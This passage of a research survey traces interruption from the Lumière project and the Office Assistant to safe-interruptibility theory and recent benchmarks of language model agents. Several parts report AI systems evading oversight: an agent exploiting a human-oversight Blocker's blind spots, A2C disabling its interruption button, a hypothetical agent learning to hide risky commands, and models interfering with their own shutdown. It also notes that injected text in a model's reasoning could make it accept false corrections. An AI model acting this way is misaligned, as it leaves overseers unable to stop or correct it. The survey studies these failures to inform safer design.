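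The agent explored at random and kept whatever earned points. This amounted to a long search for the Blocker's mistakes, though the agent had no intent to deceive. A penalty for blocked actions can't discourage an action that the Blocker fails to recognize.

### What human oversight costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours of human work from three numbers: the time a person needs for each observation, the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong this gives

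$$0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The middle number was low because an untrained agent often attempts catastrophes. It rose from 166 to about 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples to teach the Blocker one very simple rule would take about 110 days without a break.

Other games would take even longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent can die by walking off a ledge, a learning algorithm of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch all of those frames. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years.

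They suggest several ways to reduce the person's work, such as having the agent seek out catastrophes early in training, while the person is still watching. The person could also take a break while the agent was in familiar territory and return when it was about to enter a new room. But the program that decided when to call the person back would have to catch every new kind of danger, so it would need to be as reliable as the Blocker.

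## Why the models had no capable agents before language models

The learning agents that researchers interrupted in the experiments of 2016 and 2017 crossed small grids or played Atari games, but part of the theory behind those experiments was about machines that could outwit the person at the stop button. In the work on interrupting people, the theory also covered more than the systems could do. Horvitz's threshold could apply to any kind of help, but LookOut could only help with appointments. These models may all have described agents, whether interrupting or being interrupted, that were more capable than any that existed.

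| Years | Agents | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1997 | Microsoft's Lumière prototype and Office Assistant | Guess which help topic a user needed |
| 1998–2001 | LookOut and PRIORITIES | Fill in an appointment, rank email by urgency |
| 2000 | Electric Elves | Delay or cancel meetings, order lunch |
| 2016 | Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa | Learn a table of values for a small, finite world |
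| 2016 | The universal agent | Learn any deterministic computable environment, in theory; no computer can run it |
| 2017 | Neural networks such as Rainbow and A2C | Play small games |

The conclusion is right about some of the models and wrong about others, because they needed different things from the agent.

### What each model needed from its agent

An agent that interrupts someone to offer help must be able to do something worth the disturbance. Suppose a needless offer wastes 10 seconds of the user's time. If the help saves 2 seconds, then under Horvitz's formula the program should offer help only when it is at least 10/(10 + 2) ≈ 83% sure that the user wants it. If the help saves 10 minutes, 10/(10 + 600) ≈ 1.6% is enough. A program that could do very little therefore had to guess its user's wishes very accurately. An alert about a message doesn't have this problem, because its value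 comes from whoever wrote the message.

Another ability is resuming or adapting a long task after an interruption. Few programs of the time worked on anything long enough for this to matter. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan, Horvitz and colleagues, points out that earlier personal assistants matched a request, such as setting an alarm, to a fixed skill and did not adapt to the results of a previous step. A Q-learning agent does not need this ability either, because it can carry on from whatever state the operator leaves it in. After an interruption, an agent organising a trip has to remember which steps it has finished and check that they still make sense.

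Some of the safety models also assume that the agent understands what a stop button is. Omohundro's chess robot has to work out that it can't play while switched off. In Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 scheme, the stop signal makes the agent follow another policy whether or not it knows why. They suggest the signal could be a digitally signed message. An agent can also learn to disable its button without understanding it. A2C did this in the gridworld test because pressing a certain square happened to be followed by more reward.

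| Model | Work worth interrupting someone for | Resuming or adapting a long task | Understanding the stop button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about messages (1999) | No | No | No |
| Unprompted help (Lumière, LookOut) | Yes | No | No |
| Safe interruptibility (2016) | No | No | No |
| Utility indifference, off-switch game | No | No | Yes |
| Interruptions announced in advance | No | Yes | Yes |

Orseau and Armstrong left open how an agent should handle an interruption it is told about in advance. A robot unpacking glasses, for example, might be told at 1.40 that it will be switched off from 2 to 3. It has to judge whether it can finish in twenty minutes. If it can't, it should leave the glasses somewhere safe, record where it stopped and continue at 3. It also has to understand that the notice is about itself, and accept it. The work can be dull, since here the person is interrupting the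 robot. A designer could add the time until shutdown to the states of a Q-learning agent, but would have to anticipate every kind of notice and every kind of job.

### The Lumière project

Microsoft's attempt to build an assistant into Office is the best-documented case of an agent whose help was supposed to justify an interruption. Its research division started the Lumière project in 1993 to infer what people using software were trying to do. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) reports that the researchers first tested how well human experts could do this. Excel experts sat in a separate room, watched a user's screen and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor. They didn't know which tasks the user had been given, and the user believed the advice came from an experimental help system.

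The experts could recognise users' goals, though with difficulty, and were usually unsure whether their advice would help. Bad advice did damage because users took it seriously and started trying the features it mentioned, which made the experts think they had guessed right and give more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began sentences with "if you are trying to...".

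This matters for the threshold model in two ways. First, a wrong guess can do much more harm than making the user close a window. Second, once a program has given advice, the user's next action is poor evidence of what the user originally wanted. A program that did not account for its own influence would make the experts' mistake and become more confident while misleading the user.

The Lumière prototype for Excel covered about 40 problems. It looked for signs such as a search through several menus, a sudden pause, or a dialog box that the user opened and closed without using. Older signs counted for less, and experts set a half-life for some of them, measured in user actions. A Bayesian network used this evidence to estimate how likely each problem was and, separately, how likely the user was to want help at that moment.

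If the second estimate passed a threshold, a small window appeared with advice. In one example, the user had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. The user could keep typing, and if they ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and disappeared. *Lumiere Project* describes a slider in the window that let the user move the threshold, from "bother me less" to "bother me more". The prototype did not offer unprompted help again until its best guesses had changed. It could also wait until the end of the session, when an interruption would disrupt almost nothing, and then give its advice and recommend topics to read about.

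### What Microsoft shipped

The Office Assistant came out with Office 97 in January 1997. It covered up to thousands of goals in each program, but with much shallower models. It considered only a few recent actions and kept no record of the user's skills. When someone typed a question, it ignored what they had just been doing. Microsoft also left out the part that decided when to offer help, so the Bayesian system worked only when the user asked. The Office team added a fairly simple set of rules to show tips unprompted. Horvitz writes that his group worried when they heard of this plan, because they thought it would distract people.

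One rule made the Assistant notorious. If someone opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed Return, an animated paperclip showed a message saying that they seemed to be writing a letter. Steven Sinofsky, who led the Office 97 design team, calls this rule "really *the* mistake" in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, a chapter of his memoir *Hardcore Software*.

Users complained at once. Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997) quotes people online calling the Assistant "obnoxious", "pesky" and "rude". Sinofsky told the magazine that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that several companies were upgrading because of the Assistant. Trower (2010), who worked at Microsoft, recalls in *Bob and Beyond* that after installation the Assistant blocked the program until the user acknowledged it. Most of its characters did a little dance when the user saved a file, and one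 that looked like Einstein sneezed when the user dismissed it. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in 2001, according to Fortune (2016). Microsoft's *More about learning from the past* also mentions letters from users who loved "the little guy".

### Would a better model of interruption have saved it?

Horvitz blames the rules that replaced Lumière's method for what went wrong. Sinofsky instead says that the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. Sinofsky was hurt when a Microsoft researcher told *The Economist* that Office should have used more of the technology.

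Judging by the letter rule, each of them seems partly right. The rule was nearly always right about the user's goal, since people who type "Dear" and a name usually are writing a letter, so a better estimate of the goal would have changed little. But someone who types a greeting without hesitation shows no sign of needing help. Lumière estimated the need for help separately from the goal, so it would probably not have offered help in such cases and would have annoyed fewer people.

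It would not have made the help any better. The Assistant couldn't write the letter, and anyone who accepted its offer got what Sinofsky calls an "incredibly complicated" series of options, most of which went unused. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019), a study of later jokes about the paperclip, likewise describes an assistant that "fell critically short in its ability to actually assist". Lumière's prototype, too, could only point people to advice. It covered 40 problems in one program, using a model that experts helped to build by hand, and nobody showed that the method would work for thousands.

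Other complaints had simpler causes. *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, from the computing historians' group SIGCIS, notes that experienced users found the paperclip condescending and that new users got tired of seeing the same suggestion repeatedly. Lumière kept a record of what each user already knew, which would have helped with both problems. Swartz's *Why People Hate the Paperclip* found that an assistant's label, appearance and manners also affect how people respond to it, so an assistant that timed its interruptions perfectly could still irritate people, for instance by telling jokes.

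### Other explanations

A more capable agent would still have faced several other obstacles. Utilities were hard to obtain, as the surveys of clinicians and the Gmail team's experience suggest. Lumière's slider avoided this problem by letting users set the threshold directly, but they still had to find a suitable setting by trial and error.

People also differ, and the Interruption Workbench's models did not carry over from one subject to the other. Hui and Boutilier write in *Who's Asking For Help?* that it is hard for software to tailor its help partly because it is uncertain what individuals need and how they prefer to interact.

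The sensors were another problem. Salon warned that even the limited Office Assistant "is watching you", and the Workbench needed a camera behind the user's shoulder. Ordinary Excel did not report what its users were doing, so the Excel team had to make a special version for Lumière. Privacy may have kept the more elaborate systems out of ordinary offices, but it can't explain the Assistant's failure, because the Assistant observed so little.

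A more useful agent would have made some of these problems less serious. Weak agents needed accurate models of their users, which were the hardest thing to build. In the earlier example, the designer assumes that an unwanted offer of help wastes 10 seconds of the user's time. If it actually wastes 30 seconds, the correct threshold for help that saves ten minutes is 4.8% instead of 1.6%, so the mistake makes no difference when the program is at least 5% sure the user wants the help. For help that saves 2 seconds, the correct threshold is 94% instead of 83%, so a program that is 90% sure will interrupt when it shouldn't.

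None of this applies to the safety papers, whose agents were often deliberately far-fetched. A result about the robots of 2016 could not have addressed the concern about "superintelligent" machines. But Orseau and Armstrong also considered more immediate uses. An operator might take over a misbehaving robot, or borrow it for a job it never learned and would get no reward for. Being able to do this could be useful with any robot that learns by trial and error.

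The original claim also has counterexamples. Electric Elves managed real meetings for half a year, and many Microsoft employees used PRIORITIES, though without its calculation of interruption costs. Office 95 shipped with Lumière's method for interpreting typed questions, which ran only when people asked for help. So the agents of the time were good enough for alerts, simple questions and help on request. But researchers lacked an agent whose unprompted help was worth much, and one that could understand a coming shutdown and prepare for it.

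### Carrying the older principles over

Language model agents can write the letter, and researchers have gone back to the 1999 work to decide when these agents should interrupt. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) and *DelegationBench* (2026), both about when an agent should consult its user, cite Horvitz's paper on mixed-initiative interfaces. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also builds on that work, but observes that the older systems decided about one possible service or notification within a limited interaction. An agent that runs for longer may also need to keep watching, remember something for later or pass a problem to someone else.

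*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's choice between acting, asking and doing nothing with a fourth option, "assist", such as offering a draft that the user can reject. It also makes an important change to the expected-utility rule. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that its user wants to pay a supplier. Paying is worth 100 if the agent is right and −1,000 if it is wrong, so the expected value of paying without asking is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. If asking always prevents the mistake but reduces the value by 15, its expected value is 99 − 15 = 84, so the 1999 rule would have the agent pay without asking. Under the 2026 framework, the agent may not pay unless it knows that the user has authorised the payment, however large the expected benefit.

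Asking too late is also a new problem. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* dealt with help that came too early, while the user was still reading. An agent that works for an hour before it asks may already have done something the user can't undo. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) starts from a rule under which a model hands over a decision if its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. To use made-up numbers, if the agent's expected loss is 8, the expert's is 3 and the cost of asking is 2, the agent should ask. But the expert can do less once the agent has acted. If the agent has already sent half of a batch of emails and the expert's expected loss has risen to 7, asking is no longer worth it, and the agent should have asked before it started.

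Interface design still matters even though models have become more capable. Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu (2025), in *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, argue that better algorithms alone won't fix unpredictable output or a lack of transparency, and that users need interfaces that let them share control with the agent. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can’t Use Agents*, had 31 people try two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents often did not work as they expected and lacked abilities needed for collaboration.

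Bansal and colleagues keep the older idea that an agent should resolve important doubts about its user's goal, as well as the warning against asking too often. An agent looking for papers by "Peter Clark" could ask which one the user means, or pick the one the user has cited before. They also describe an agent that reports every small change to a user's social media posts, until the user overlooks the one notice that mattered. They want the agent to get permission before taking costly or irreversible actions.

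They add a question that did not arise in the 1999 models: whether a person can interrupt the agent without side effects. In one of their examples, an agent plans a holiday by emailing hotels to negotiate prices and then booking one. A user who stops it halfway may leave several hotels waiting for a reply, and will need to know what the agent has already promised them.

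## 2023 to 2026: interrupting language model agents

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Software developers were the first to use these agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence about how people interrupt agents comes from coding.

### How often people stop a running agent

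Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people interrupt Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Users who let the agent run have more need to interrupt it, because they can't catch its mistakes by reviewing each action beforehand.

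In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% of interruptions changed the requirements, so people seldom interrupted because they had changed their minds. (Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, since privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.)

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *SWE-chat*, a study of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, people interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, while the agent asked for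 clarification in about 3%. The two studies report roughly similar rates of human interruption and differ mainly in how often the agent asks. They may have counted questions differently, and developers who publish their logs may not be typical users.

Most corrections come after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues found that people objected to the agent's work in about 46% of their prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it.

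### Changing a request halfway through

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, introduced InterruptBench, a test of how well agents handle a message that changes their task. They started with 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a forum, an online shop and a map. For each task, they used a language model to write a faulty first request and a later message that corrected it by adding a missing detail, revising a mistake or retracting an unnecessary requirement. They then checked the results by hand.

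The researchers first let each agent work through the faulty request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message 60% of the way through, and let the agent continue from there. An agent that had taken ten actions would therefore get the message after the sixth. These are the results for added details, where a token is a word or part of a word:

| Model | Success within 30 further actions | Extra tokens written per task |
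|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 138 (8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 671 (22%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 1,699 (44%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 186 (20%) |
| Qwen3 | 26% | 38 (13%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 89 (3%) |

Opus had already reached about 50% after ten further actions, so agents that adapted mostly did so quickly. The interruptions hardly changed the number of actions per task. They mainly made the models write more, and Haiku wrote the most extra text on tasks it failed with or without the message.

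An agent that never got the message could still succeed by luck or because the fault didn't matter to its route. The published counts give these success rates for Opus:

| Type of message | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% |

The message clearly helped, but these figures don't measure how much harm the interruption did, because Opus would probably have failed some of the remaining 45% of tasks even without being interrupted. Measuring the harm would require comparing the interrupted agents with agents that had the correct request from the start.

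Zou and colleagues came closer to measuring the harm in another experiment, which split the necessary information over three messages of mixed types. Once Opus had received all three, it succeeded in 42% of tasks, compared with 55% when a single addition completed the request. DeepSeek's rate was 21% instead of 30%, while Haiku's was about the same in both cases. The final tasks were identical, so having to change course repeatedly may explain some of the loss, although the mixed messages may also have been harder to apply. The researchers emphasize that success generally rose with each further message, but this is expected because each one contained information the agent needed.

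In one failed attempt, an agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland, a local museum, instead. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. A successful agent replaced the starting point and had the map recalculate the route.

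Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and in 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. Sonnet's rate fell from 47% to 42%, a difference of eight tasks that could be chance.

### Newer models and other interruptions

*SWE-Touch* (2026) tests models newer than Claude Opus 4.5, with users who edit the code while the agent is working on it. On longer tasks, the edits arrived at fixed points, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 did as well as usual on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks but substantially worse on the DeepSWE tasks. GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.7 Max showed the opposite pattern. Most models took more steps after the edits, but the extra steps didn't make up for the damage. Edits during a task therefore remain a problem even for better models, and a good result on one set of tasks doesn't reliably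 predict the result on another.

People often interrupt voice agents while they are speaking. *IHBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is explaining which documents an insurance claim needs when the caller says that an address was wrong. The agent has to stop talking, correct the address and resume at the right step, without repeating what the caller has already heard. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Live succeeded on 70% of changed requests, but its completion rate for reporting results was only 15%. Agents had trouble keeping track of what they still had to tell the user. People make a similar mistake when they skip or repeat a step after an interruption.

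In all these tests, the interruption concerns the task in progress. Gillie and Broadbent's players instead had to do something unrelated and then return to their game. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) sets a comparable problem for agents that navigate a physical or simulated space. The agent carries out an inserted task and then has to resume its original route from wherever that task has left it.

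### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted this reasoning while models solved mathematics and programming problems. They cut it off at points between 10% and 90% of its full length, inserted an instruction or a correction, and let the model continue. They mainly tested three fairly small open models, because commercial services don't let outsiders write into a model's reasoning.

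Each kind of interruption led to a typical failure:

| Interruption | Typical failure | Researchers' name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and answer now | The model keeps reasoning inside its answer, which can become ten times as long | Reasoning leakage |
| Answer faster | The model abandons its reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer | Panic |
| A correction to the problem | The model doubts the correction and continues with the original problem | Self-doubt |

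Models that had to answer at once usually did better the later they were interrupted. But when a user interrupted early to save time, the answer could be very long. On programming problems, the models often continued their reasoning in code comments. Asking them to hurry did little harm on easy problems but lowered accuracy by up to 30% on hard ones.

Corrections did the most damage, with drops of up to 60% when they came late. In one example, a problem says that a jury gives each band a score from 0 to y, and the correction changes the range to 1 to y. The model rereads the problem, finds the 0 again and starts to question the correction. Wu and colleagues attribute about 80% of the errors after corrections to this kind of doubt, at least when the correction came 30% of the way through. (They used another language model to identify it.)

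Adding a few sentences in the model's own voice, including "I have verified that the update is provided by the user," eliminated the drop on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder problems. Continuing after the correction then usually took less text than starting again.

However, the model had not verified anything, and anyone able to write into its reasoning could use the same sentence to make it accept a false correction. Some doubt was also reasonable, because the correction appeared in the middle of the model's reasoning, where users don't normally write. If the message were digitally signed, as Orseau and Armstrong suggested for stop signals, software outside the model could check the signature, and the model would not have to judge from the wording whether the message was genuine.

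### Agents that interrupt each other

When several language model agents work together, they spend much of their time writing messages to each other. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) presents a method that lets the agent receiving a message interrupt the sender once it has read enough. The sender sends its message in chunks of 16 tokens, and the receiver decides after each chunk whether to interrupt.

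Models told only to interrupt when they were ready interrupted much too early. In a meeting-scheduling task, they interrupted after the first chunk 87.6% of the time, although a typical message was almost four chunks long. They missed information and had to ask for it, so the average number of messages rose from 11.5 to 15. In a guessing game, a model usually rated its understanding as good or full even when its guess was wrong.

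The researchers therefore trained a model, HandRaiser, to choose better moments. For each point where it could interrupt, they simulated how the conversation might continue and compared the results with letting the sender finish. They labelled an interruption as good if it reduced the total number of tokens without making the agents less successful. Like the 1999 alert rule, this method weighs benefits against costs, but the researchers could measure both by simulation, without asking anyone for a price.

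Each decision costs one token. For a message of L tokens in chunks of l tokens, the decisions cost at most L/l, and cutting even one chunk saves l. The saving is larger whenever

$$l > \sqrt{L}$$

so chunks of 16 tokens are long enough for any message of up to 256 tokens.

HandRaiser reduced communication by 32.2% on average across three tasks, with similar or better success rates. Most of this saving was possible without interruptions, since asking the senders to be concise reduced communication by about 27.5% on the same tasks, according to the published averages. When all three agents in the scheduling task could interrupt, each round became about 38% shorter, but the number of rounds rose from 13 to 20, which offset most of the saving.

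### When an agent should ask its user

Horvitz's 1999 thresholds determined when a program would act, ask or do nothing. Researchers working on language model agents mostly keep his comparison of expected values but don't set fixed thresholds. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object that confidence thresholds need separate tuning for each task. Their agent estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its decision, and asks the question if that improvement outweighs the user's effort in answering. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned thresholds.

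In the simple case from 1999, the two approaches agree. Let p be the probability that the user wants help, B the benefit of giving wanted help, and H the harm of giving unwanted help. An agent that doesn't ask loses (1 − p)H on average by acting and pB by doing nothing, compared with an agent that knows what the user wants. A correct answer is therefore worth

$$\min\,[\,pB,\ (1-p)H\,]$$

If a question costs c, the agent should ask when this value is greater than c. This happens when p lies between c/B and 1 − c/H, the same thresholds as in the 1999 model. The newer approach is more general because it also works when a request has many possible meanings, each with its own probability.

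*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent, REVOIR, that works in a similar way. It simulates what it would do after each possible answer to a question and compares the result with acting immediately. On one benchmark, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than an agent that always asked.

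These methods still require a figure for the cost of a question. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) instead limit how many questions an agent may ask. They tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, on customer-service tasks with simulated users. A limit of one to three questions reduced the cost to the user by 36–73% and preserved 86–94% of the reward that agents earned with unlimited questions.

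They leave the user to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Suppose one agent scores 50 and takes 3 units of its user's attention, while a more restricted one scores 45 and takes 1.5. The first agent scores 5 more points but takes 1.5 more units of attention, a gain of about 3.3 points per extra unit. The restricted agent is better for anyone who values a unit of attention at more than 3.3 points.

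In this scheme, each question has a cost of 1 unit, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being unnecessary. Asking a customer to confirm their only order therefore has a higher cost than asking them to approve a replacement. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgments of which took more effort agreed with this measure 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite Horvitz on weighing benefits against interruptions, but their cost depends on what the question says, while his depended on what the user was doing and how the alert looked. Their cost is the same whether the user is idle or in the middle of a phone call.

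It also leaves out how far the agent has got with its task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They removed a necessary piece of information from a request and gave it to the agent later. In tasks that required several software tools, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts at these rates:

| When the agent got the missing information | Missing: what to produce | Missing: which data to use |
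|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the task | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learned 30% of the way through a task what it should produce gained only about a quarter of the benefit it would have gained by learning this at 10%. The samples were small, so the exact figures are uncertain. In coding tasks where a rule was missing, supplying it 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 56% to 68%, so the results don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that any answer after the halfway point does more harm than good.

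The difference from InterruptBench, where Opus handled late messages well, may be due to the kind of information the messages contained. An agent can change a starting point on a map in a few actions, but if it has spent most of its time producing the wrong report, it has to begin again.

When models decided for themselves when to ask questions, they asked too late. In a separate set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues base their account on older work on the value of information and on studies of interrupted people, and they don't use the 1999 thresholds either.

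In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check before changing critical or security-sensitive code. The agent would therefore have to stop before a risky change even when its instructions were clear.

### Do the theorems of 2016 and 2017 still apply?

The proofs of safe interruptibility for Q-learning assume that an agent stores its values in a table, keeps exploring forever and updates its estimates after each step. A language model agent usually does none of this while it works. Its model stays fixed, and any information about an interruption is only in the text of its context. Interrupting it therefore won't teach it to avoid later interruptions, unless it keeps notes or its developer uses the session to train a later model. While it isn't learning, it also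 doesn't need to ignore any interruptions, whereas the agents of 2016 had to ignore some in order to learn.

The original problem can return during training. Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which make a sequence of actions more likely if it ended in a high reward. The Q-learning proof doesn't cover these methods. One of them, A2C, learned to disable its interruptions in the gridworld test.

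Suppose a coding agent in training gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 if a supervisor stops it. The supervisor stops half of the runs in which the agent announces a risky command, to take a closer look. The agent averages 0.5 when it announces the command and 1 when it runs the command unannounced, so it would learn to stop announcing risky commands, although nobody objected to the announcements. Discarding the interrupted runs would fix this example, but it would hide failures if the supervisor mainly stopped runs that were going badly. The change in the agent's behavior is a prediction from the theory, and it depends on how the developer rewards interrupted runs.

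The 2016 scheme also made an interruption look like the agent's own choice, but a language model agent reads it as a message. It can misunderstand the message, apply only part of it or doubt that it is genuine, as the models in the experiments above did. Its training data also describes shutdown, so it can predict being stopped before anyone has stopped it. Yudkowsky's objection that interruptibility doesn't help with such an AI therefore applies directly to language model agents. In tests, some language models have interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task, even when instructed to allow it.

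The same knowledge could help with interruptions announced in advance, the problem that Orseau and Armstrong left open. Unlike earlier agents, a language model agent can, at least to some degree, read the notice, save its work and leave notes for later. Whether it accepts the shutdown depends on the preferences it learned in training, so the 2015 work on corrigibility is more relevant to it than the proofs about learning from interruptions.

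Language model agents in a group can use ordinary messages to send the interruption signal that El Mhamdi and colleagues' method needs. If a developer trains the agents together, the training software also has to exclude the interrupted steps from the training data, because a message alone doesn't remove them.

### Guidance and law

Stopping an agent should not depend on the agent alone if it can misread or doubt the request. The 2026 Singapore Consensus defines interruptibility to include tamper-proof controls for stopping an agent and for pausing, redirecting and reversing its actions. The guidance published with it recommends building these controls outside the agent's reasoning and adding intermediate measures, such as slowing the agent down or cutting off its access to other systems, so that an operator can limit the agent without shutting it down completely.

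The results from InterruptBench suggest that redirecting an agent is harder than stopping it, because software can stop an agent whatever the model does, while redirecting it requires the agent to change its own plan. It may also be impossible to undo some of what the agent has already done. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but an agent that takes hundreds of actions could easily take one of these before anyone stops it.

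In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene or to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The duty covers an agent only if the Act classes it as high-risk. It does not apply yet, because an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).
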